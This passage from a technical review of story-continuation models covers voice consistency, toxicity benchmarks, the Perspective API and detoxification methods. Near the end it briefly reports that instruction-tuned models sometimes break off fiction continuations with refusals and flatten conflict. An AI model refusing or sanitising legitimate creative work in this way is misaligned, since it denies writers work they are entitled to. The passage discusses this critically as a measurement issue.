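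*EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) comes closer to this control by using an author's name, a more recent counterpart to the genre token. Models learn to write passages by 30 authors, given only the author's name. In the test, they also receive a summary of what to write about, and each author is paired with summaries from several genres. Many passages must therefore combine an author's style with a subject the author rarely wrote about, which makes it harder to mistake topic for style.

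### Testing whether the prompt matters

A model can only keep the voice of an opening if the opening affects its predictions. See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, measured this with a test that Fan and colleagues had introduced. They took 1,000 human stories from WritingPrompts and paired each with its true prompt $x_0$ and nine random ones, $x_1$ to $x_9$. For a story $y$, the model passes if

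$$p(y \mid x_0) > p(y \mid x_i) \quad \text{for all } i = 1, \ldots, 9.$$

A model that ignored its prompts would pass about 10% of the time. The Fusion model passed 39.8% of the time and the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same stories, 80.2%. The gap is striking because Fan and colleagues designed the Fusion model to make stories follow their prompts. They had reported only 16.3% for it, and they told See and colleagues that changes in the code might explain the higher score. It's therefore unwise to compare such scores across papers.

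The test measures sensitivity to topic more than to voice. If a story mentions the Queen of England and only one prompt does, a model can find the right prompt without using style at all. A test for voice could keep the events fixed and tell the boat opening in ten voices, such as a police report, a bedtime story and a letter from the brother, then have people continue each one. A model that is sensitive to voice should give each continuation its highest probability after the matching opening.

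High sensitivity isn't always good. When See and colleagues let GPT-2 choose from only a few tokens at each step, it copied many more words from the prompt than people did. The test also measures how the model reads human stories, not what it writes.

See and colleagues examined the style of the generated text by counting parts of speech. When decoding was limited to a few candidates for each word, both models used more verbs and pronouns than human writers, fewer nouns and adjectives, and shorter sentences. Many of the verbs were forms of "to be", as in "I was always so excited". With the whole vocabulary available, the proportions were close to those in human writing, except that both models still used too few proper nouns. Limiting the candidates can therefore flatten a voice that the model is able to produce.

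GPT-2's three-word sequences became as varied as human ones at $k = 600$, but its sequences of three parts of speech, which reflect sentence patterns, did so only at $k = 6{,}000$. At that setting the text made little sense, so raising $k$ that far does not solve the problem. See and colleagues did not use human raters or test T5 or BART.

### Planning a style or an emotion first

Another remedy is to decide on the style before writing any sentences. *Stylized Story Generation with Style-Guided Planning* (2021) describes a model that takes an opening and a style, plans keywords typical of that style, and then writes the story guided by them. For the documentary, the plan might be "male", "territory", "display" and "retreat".

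The team measured success by counting stylistic keywords and by comparing the overall meaning of the story with the style. Their stories did better than those of strong earlier systems on consistency of style, fluency and coherence. However, the keyword count favours a method that plans keywords, and a story can contain all four documentary words and still be a gloomy first-person confession.

Models can also follow an emotional plan. *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling* (2020) gave its models a title and a sequence of three emotions for the main character, such as joy, anger and sadness. In a five-sentence story, the first emotion applied to the first sentence, the second to the middle three and the third to the last. Some versions were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for following the sequence. *CHAE* (2022), which builds on BART,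 lets the user assign actions and emotions to each character. Both papers report that the stories followed these instructions well.

These methods can prevent an unmotivated change of mood, since the plan sets when the mood should change. They help less with voice. The mother in the boat story can go from trust to anger while the narrator's tone stays dry, and a label for her anger doesn't specify how the narrator should report it.

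A little evidence suggests that people enjoy a planned emotional curve. In *All Stories Are One Story*, players rated their enjoyment 5.26 on average with an emotional plan and 4.27 without one. The 95% ranges overlapped slightly, and the ratings were for games, where much else affects enjoyment.

### Preferring sentences that point back to the prompt

*Inverse prompting* works during decoding. The idea is that if a passage really belongs to a prompt, a model should be able to guess the prompt from the passage. Zou et al. (2021), in *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting*, introduced it for Chinese poems and long answers to questions. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Tuning*, adapted it to stories with the base version of BART:

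1. BART writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A second model estimates how probable the prompt is, given each candidate.
3. The program adds the two log probabilities, with extra weight on the second, and keeps the best candidate.
4. BART continues from there, until a chosen sentence contains the end token.

For a prompt $x$ and candidate $y$, the score is

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = 4.$$

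Take the premise "a man lies to his mother about a boat" and two invented candidates. "She put the kettle on" has a forward log probability of −8 and a backward one of −12. "She asked how a boat could sink in calm water" has −14 and −9. The scores are

$$-8 + 4(-12) = -56, \qquad -14 + 4(-9) = -50,$$

so the program keeps the question about the boat, although BART alone would prefer the kettle. That keeps the story on its subject. It could also damage a voice like that of the boat story, which depends on people *not* mentioning the boat.

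Tang and colleagues combined inverse prompting with a second technique, in which another model derives extra input vectors from each prompt. Ten judges rated stories for 500 WritingPrompts premises from 1 to 5:

| Writer | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency | Taken for human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 3.64 | 3.25 | 3.58 | 61% |
| BART | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.82 | 77% |
| GPT-2 | 3.77 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 81% |
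| Context-Tuning | 3.94 | 3.85 | 4.12 | 83% |
| Human | 4.33 | 4.01 | 4.26 | 94% |

The combined method closed about a third of the gap in relevance between BART and human writers. The judges saw no stories written without inverse prompting, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from it. Removing it made little difference on automatic measures. BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap with the human story, fell from 29.9 to 29.3.

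None of the ratings concerned voice, and a printed sample suggests why that matters. The premise is "Write a Nature Documentary about Pokémon", the fictional creatures from the video games. Context-Tuning's story mentions a Pokéball, Pikachu, the forest, and what eats what, and Tang and colleagues considered it highly relevant. But the story is a conversation between two men, one of whom tells the other that he must be kidding, rather than a documentary narration.

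Plain BART's continuation is closer to a documentary, at least in form. It describes the creatures in the present tense and the third person, with general statements about their speed and ability to communicate, though it soon contradicts itself about their communication. A reader interested in voice might prefer this version, even though one interested in facts would reject it.

Inverse prompting favours sentences from which the prompt can be recovered, whether through their voice or their topic words. A documentary voice would help the second model predict "nature documentary", but the words "forest" and "Pokémon" are an easier clue. For voice, it might work better to mask the topic words automatically and have the second model predict only a description of the style, such as "nature documentary". Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

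### Newer models keep a voice, but often their own

Recent models seldom lose their voice in the middle of a story. In *Lost in Stories*, the checker found 0.004 style errors per 10,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.068 for Qwen3-32B, both models from 2025. A model fine-tuned for long texts, Suri-I-ORPO, had 0.236.

The true rates are probably higher. When the team planted 200 style errors in stories, the checker found 35% of them, compared with 57% to 63% for the other categories. Two professional web novelists found an average of 9%. Most of the models' prompts were also requests for a story, so the voice was not set in advance.

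In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case of continuing somebody else's prose. They took 3,353 human stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish, cut them at four points, and had versions of OLMo 32B, an open decoder-only model, continue them. One version had only been pretrained. The others had also been through one or more later stages, which train a model to follow instructions, match people's preferences and give answers that software can verify.

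These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human continuation | Pretraining only | After all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The pretrained model's stories were too dramatic and varied wildly in style, while the finished model's were too calm and sounded alike. Li and colleagues also measured how far apart the three sources were in style, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The largest gap was 0.61 for the human continuations but only 0.01 for the finished model's, which were written in nearly the same prose whether the opening came from the *New Yorker* or an amateur.

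Good editing also removes excess and makes a style more even, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain the change, because stories in *The New Yorker* are carefully edited and the finished model departed most from those. However, they didn't ask readers whether the continuations seemed flat, and the tools that measured style were trained mostly on web text, which may exaggerate the distance to literary prose. The prompts may also explain part of the first change, because the pretrained model received only the opening, while the others also received an instruction.

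Giving a model samples of the desired voice doesn't fully solve the problem. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models still struggle to imitate the styles of ordinary writers. In one set-up, the model is given other texts by the author, a summary, and up to the first 50 words of the text it has to continue.

Length seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had models keep a running record of characters, past events and what still has to happen. Neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably between 10,000 and 100,000 words. The record doesn't include the narrator's voice, but one could easily add the notes from the checklist above.

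## Finding and measuring offensive text

An insult can be appropriate in a story continuation, since stories have quarrels and villains. Software that detects offensive text usually can't allow for this, because it scores a passage without taking the rest of the story into account. A reader can use it to find passages to check, but still has to work out who is insulting whom, and why.

### Four kinds of offence

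These invented examples could all follow the opening about the boat:

| Kind | Example | When it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A character insults another | "You lying toad," Mother said when the buyer rang. | When nothing in the scene has provoked it |
| The narrator turns abusive | My mother was a stupid old cow and deserved to lose it. | When the opening has set up a different kind of narrator |
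| The text insults the reader | Anyone still reading this is an idiot. | Nearly always |
| Hostility towards a group | The narrator says that people of the buyer's religion are all thieves. | Nearly always in narration; in dialogue, it depends on the story |

The mother's outburst fits because it has a cause. The narrator's outburst is a change of voice as well as an insult, since the opening reports a lie without comment. The same sentence would fit a story with a bitter narrator. An insult to the reader usually means that the model has stopped continuing the story and is perhaps imitating a comment thread.

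Hostility towards a group is the most serious kind of offensive text, and it doesn't require a slur. A character in a story about prejudice may have to say hateful things, but a reader should check that the opening calls for this and that the hatred is confined to that character. Counting the four kinds separately helps, because a single total wouldn't show that one slur in the narrator's voice matters more than ten quarrels between characters.

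Most published figures don't reflect these distinctions. They come from the Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, a definition that suits a newspaper's comment section better than a novel.

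*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used the service to score sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books. A passage in which a man named Carlos shouts at somebody, calling him a "mutt" and worse, scored 0.98, although it could be appropriate in a scene about a feud. Another passage, which describes the menacing look in a man's eyes, scored 0.84.

### What the models read in training

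Raffel and colleagues at Google filtered C4, the collection of web pages used to pretrain T5, by discarding every page that contained even one word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad" words.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured what the word list removed by comparing C4 with a version made without it. The list cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%). The removed documents averaged some 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter probably removed long stories more often than short pages.

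Much of the discarded text was harmless. The list was originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex". When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 discarded documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The filter also removed some dialects of English far more often than others. A classifier trained on tweets estimated each document's dialect. The word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of what was left. A T5 model may therefore have trouble continuing a story narrated in that dialect, even when the story contains nothing offensive. The filter could also miss hateful text that contained none of the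 listed words.

Lewis and colleagues pretrained BART on a different mixture, 160 GB of news, books, stories and web text that had also been used for an earlier model, RoBERTa. It included BookCorpus and OpenWebText, a copy of the web collection used to train GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues scored both for toxicity and found that 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents and 9.1% of 100,000 sentences from BookCorpus were toxic. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts documents and the other sentences. The figure for books also doesn't show how many of the toxic sentences were spoken by villains.

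Qi and colleagues trained one version of ProphetNet on 16 GB of text from BookCorpus and Wikipedia, and another on 160 GB of text similar to BART's training data. They reported no toxicity test for either. In the ProphetNet-X paper, they describe a later dialogue version trained further on 60 million Reddit conversations. For stories, ProphetNet without the dialogue training is the safer choice.

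None of this proves that T5 writes less offensive stories than BART. Fine-tuning can teach T5 words that C4 left out, and the WritingPrompts forum's rule against general profanity doesn't keep out stories that are cruel without swearing. Before fine-tuning, it's worth scoring the training stories for offensiveness and reading those with the highest scores. Authors' rants and purposeless slurs should go, but insults that suit their scene can stay, because a model trained on stories without quarrels is unlikely to write a good one.

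### RealToxicityPrompts

The best-known test uses sentences from the web instead of stories. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, so offensive sentences make up a much larger share of the dataset than of the web. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by themselves.

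Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, with up to 20 tokens each, using nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$. The results consist of two measures:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
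|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.52 | 50% | 0.73 | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.49 | 44% | 0.71 | 82% |

All the models in the table are decoder-only. CTRL has 1.6 billion parameters and takes a code that specifies the kind of text to write. GPT-3 was more than 1,000 times as large as GPT-2 Small but did no better, so size alone didn't help. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained only on BookCorpus, had the highest scores. That suggests fine-tuning on fiction could raise a model's scores too.

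A toxicity probability of 48% doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. Both measures look for the worst of 25 attempts. If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the chance that 25 of them include at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40.$$

GPT-2's 48% would correspond to a rate of about 2.6% per continuation if all the prompts were equally risky.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some were innocent and ended with an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of". Fiction often contains dialogue, so a test of a story model should include prompts that end just before a character speaks.

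Longer continuations are also more likely to contain toxic text. A 350-token story contains 17 full stretches of 20 tokens. If each had a 1% chance of being toxic, the story would have about a 16% chance of containing at least one toxic stretch. A test with 20-token continuations can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in use.

The dataset is less suited to testing BART because its prompts come from OpenWebText, which was part of BART's training data. BART may therefore have been trained on the original endings of the sentences.

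### Why old scores can't be compared

Stanford University's benchmark HELM includes a shorter version of the test, with 1,000 prompts and five continuations each. This version mainly measures the *toxic fraction*, the share of all continuations that are toxic. A model whose continuations are toxic 2% of the time would have a toxic fraction of 0.02, but a toxicity probability of about 0.10 with five continuations and 0.40 with 25.

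HELM's models include the 11-billion-parameter T5, but a low score for offensive text would be hard to interpret. Unmodified T5 models tend to copy the prompt or stop almost at once, so they could score low just because they write little new text. A useful score for T5 or BART would have to come from a version trained to write stories.

Even scores from the same test may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, unchanged, through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

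They also rescored the existing output of the 37 models in HELM, which was then only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which moved 24 models up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (first is the least toxic), although its output was the same.

A related mistake is to rescore the continuations but keep the old labels for the prompts. Many prompts in the group labelled "toxic" in 2020 no longer counted as toxic in 2023, so a model tested on that group looked safer than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text they compare, record the date, and publish the continuations so that others can rescore them.

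### The end of Perspective

Soon nobody will be able to follow that advice with Perspective. The service was still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it closes on December 31 and has accepted no new access requests since February. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare later tools against them.

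They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. That is about 90 words, and the average WritingPrompts story has 734, so an insult in the fifth paragraph would probably not have affected the score. Any long continuation needs to be split into short passages of equal length, each scored separately.

The service also ignored context, giving the same words the same score whether a villain or the narrator said them. It scored some harmless sentences as toxic because they named an identity, such as "I am a gay man", and it missed much hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one toxicity score can't represent different kinds of harm.

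It's also unclear what a given score means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right for such data, so that the odds of the text being toxic are 4 to 1. If only 2% of the passages in a set of stories are toxic, the odds for a passage with that score are

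$$4 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.08,$$

which is a probability of about 8%. Most of the passages with a score of 0.8 would then be harmless. On the other hand, when the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves, they agreed with the service 80% of the time, so the scores are still useful for deciding what to read first.

Detoxify, the most widely used open replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with a fixed version for new projects, and human labels where possible.

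A written policy is useful for fiction because it can instruct the judging model to flag abuse in the narration and insults to the reader, but to ignore a provoked character's insults. The policy's wording affects the results, so it has to stay the same for every story model in a comparison. Like any automatic judge, the judging model must first be checked against people's judgements, and some of the test passages should contain insults that fit the story.

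### Does decoding change how offensive a story is?

Decoding can make a model's output more or less offensive, depending on the prompt. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 Large and CTRL write up to 200 tokens for each of 5,000 WritingPrompts premises, and scored the output with Perspective. They then repeated the experiment with 5,000 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

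For the story premises, allowing more unlikely tokens generally raised toxicity. With nucleus sampling, GPT-2's scores began to rise at about $p = 0.9$ and CTRL's at about $p = 0.8$. A lower temperature reduced toxicity. For the toxic prompts, these trends reversed, and beam search made the output much more toxic, especially with larger beams.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an offensive word has a probability of 0.01 after a harmless opening. Top-k sampling will probably remove it. After a hostile opening, the same word might be the most likely one, with a probability of 0.50. If the tokens that top-k sampling keeps have a total probability of 0.80, the word's probability rises to

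$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625.$$

Cautious decoding therefore keeps a calm story calm, but it can also keep a nasty one nasty.

Xu and colleagues recommend a $p$ of 0.8 to 0.9 or a $k$ of 20 to 40 for creative writing, but small differences in $k$ hardly matter. GPT-2's average score was 0.216 at $k = 10$, 0.206 at $k = 20$ and 0.209 at $k = 40$.

GPT-2's stories scored higher for toxicity than the web pages it learned from, which averaged 0.133. This could mean that language models amplify the toxicity of their training data, or that stories score higher than web pages whoever writes them. A fairer comparison would use the human stories for the same premises.

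The only figures here for T5 and BART come from a very different task. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, fine-tuned the base versions of both models, and three others, to answer hateful messages with a calm argument. These are the average toxicity scores of the replies, with the number of replies in brackets:

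| Decoding | T5 Base | BART-base |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 0.41 (32) | 0.49 (37) |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.92 | 0.39 (49) | 0.43 (44) |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 0.34 (50) | 0.40 (61) |
| Top-k and nucleus combined | 0.32 (69) | 0.39 (58) |

Beam search had the highest score for both models. This agrees with the results for GPT-2 and CTRL after toxic prompts, which are comparable because every input here was hateful. But the groups are small and contain replies to different messages. For each message, each model wrote five replies with each of four decoding methods, and software kept the one of the 20 that best matched a human answer. A decoding method's average therefore depends partly on which messages its replies were kept for.

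The scores also measure offence poorly in this case. A reply that defends a religious group has to name it, and Perspective tends to score text that names such groups too high. One of BART's printed replies begins by saying that most Muslims are peaceful, then asks how anyone can say this about a religion that promotes terror and war. The reply repeats the hateful claim while appearing to reject it, which a count of rude words would miss.

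The replies averaged about two sentences, so they don't show how often T5 or BART writes something offensive in a story. The experiment with story premises doesn't show this either, because it used GPT-2 and CTRL, which are decoder-only models. A much better test would be to run the fine-tuned T5 or BART on the same openings, including some hostile ones, with two or three decoding settings.

### Ways to remove offensive text, and what they do to fiction

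Gehman and colleagues compared several remedies on GPT-2. The table shows how often at least one continuation of a prompt was still toxic:

| Remedy | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Label for non-toxic text | 44% | 84% |
| Word filter | 43% | 81% |
| Higher scores for non-toxic words | 39% | 80% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |

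The **word filter** gives every word on the list used to filter C4 a probability of zero during decoding. It helped very little. One likely reason is that the sentence is already leading to an insult by the time the model reaches a forbidden word, so the model picks a different insult. The filter misses cruel sentences that contain no listed words, such as "nobody would miss you". It would also block harmless uses of listed words, such as a midwife in a story telling parents the "sex" of their baby.

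**PPLM** uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal values at every step. It seems to be the best remedy in the table, but the comparison wasn't fair. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the team generated only 10 for each prompt instead of 25. If all the prompts were equally risky, GPT-2 without any remedy would have had a toxicity probability of only

$$1 - 0.52^{10/25} \approx 0.23$$

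with 10 continuations. The prompts differed, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 23% and 48%, but PPLM's advantage is clearly smaller than it looks. In the later experiment with story premises, it lowered GPT-2's average score only from 0.216 to 0.187.

**Re-ranking** did better in that experiment. Xu and colleagues fed GPT-2 toxic prompts, collected about 130,000 of the resulting texts, and fine-tuned a second GPT-2 on them. At each step, the program takes the original model's $k$ most likely tokens and favours those to which the toxic model assigns the lowest probability. With $k = 10$, the average score for story premises fell to 0.140.

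The catch is that the program no longer takes the original model's preferences into account once it has the list of candidates. Within the list, a token's chance of selection is proportional to $1/q$, where $q$ is its probability in the toxic model. Take the sentence "Mother called him a", with three candidates and invented probabilities:

| Next word | Original model | Toxic model | After re-ranking |
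|---|---|---|---|
| liar | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| saint | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

If a mother in a story has just learned that her son lied about the boat, the method will probably have her call him a saint. The method has a setting that gives the original model some influence. The team set it to zero for the strongest effect, but a story writer would want it higher. The re-ranked texts were also more varied than GPT-2's, though that doesn't mean they made sense.

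**Further training** on non-toxic text was the most effective of the remedies in Gehman's table that needed less computation. The team selected about 150,000 web documents from the 2% with the lowest toxicity scores and continued GPT-2's training on them. GPT-2 still predicted ordinary web text almost as well, with perplexity rising from 18.0 to 18.6. But for more than half of the toxic prompts, at least one of the model's 25 continuations was still toxic.

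The equivalent for a story model would be to fine-tune it only on the lowest-scoring stories. That would remove most villains and family arguments, and Carlos's feud would be among the first removed. It would probably also remove dialogue in some dialects, because Perspective gave higher scores to text that was more likely to be in African American English. It's better to remove particular kinds of offence from the training stories by hand or with a written policy than to set a limit on the score.

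The least damaging approach is often to leave the model unchanged and check its finished continuations. A program can generate several, divide them into passages and set aside any that an offensive-text classifier gives a high score. Someone then reads the flagged passages and restores those in which the insult fits the story. The classifier may miss some offensive text, so the reader should also check a random sample of low-scoring passages. In a live writing tool, nobody can read the text first, so the program could instead withhold a flagged continuation and generate another, although this would block some good scenes.

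### Instruction-tuned models

Training models to follow instructions has reduced the problem considerably. In January 2026, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven small and medium-sized open models, again with Perspective. The models are decoder-only and well behind the leading ones of 2026, but two of them came in both a basic and an instruction-tuned version:

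| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages shouldn't be compared with GPT-2's 48%, because the prompts and the version of Perspective were different, and the paper's definition of toxicity probability is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an average toxicity score, but Llama's 98.8% is higher than its expected maximum of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The figure may instead be the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which is the usual definition. The two versions of each model can be compared more safely, because both went through the same test.

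Part of the improvement may come from refusals, which lower the toxicity score but are failed continuations. One of the printed outputs begins with an insult and then breaks off with a refusal to engage with that kind of language.

The instruction-tuned models still often wrote toxic text after toxic prompts, which isn't always wrong in fiction. If a story opens with a bully cornering a smaller boy, the next line should probably be unpleasant. A model that makes the bully polite gets a better toxicity score but writes a worse story. *Narrative Flattening* found that the fully trained OLMo wrote much less conflict than the human authors did, which points to the same risk. A test for offensive text should therefore include a few openings that call for an insult, and count a continuation without one as a failure.
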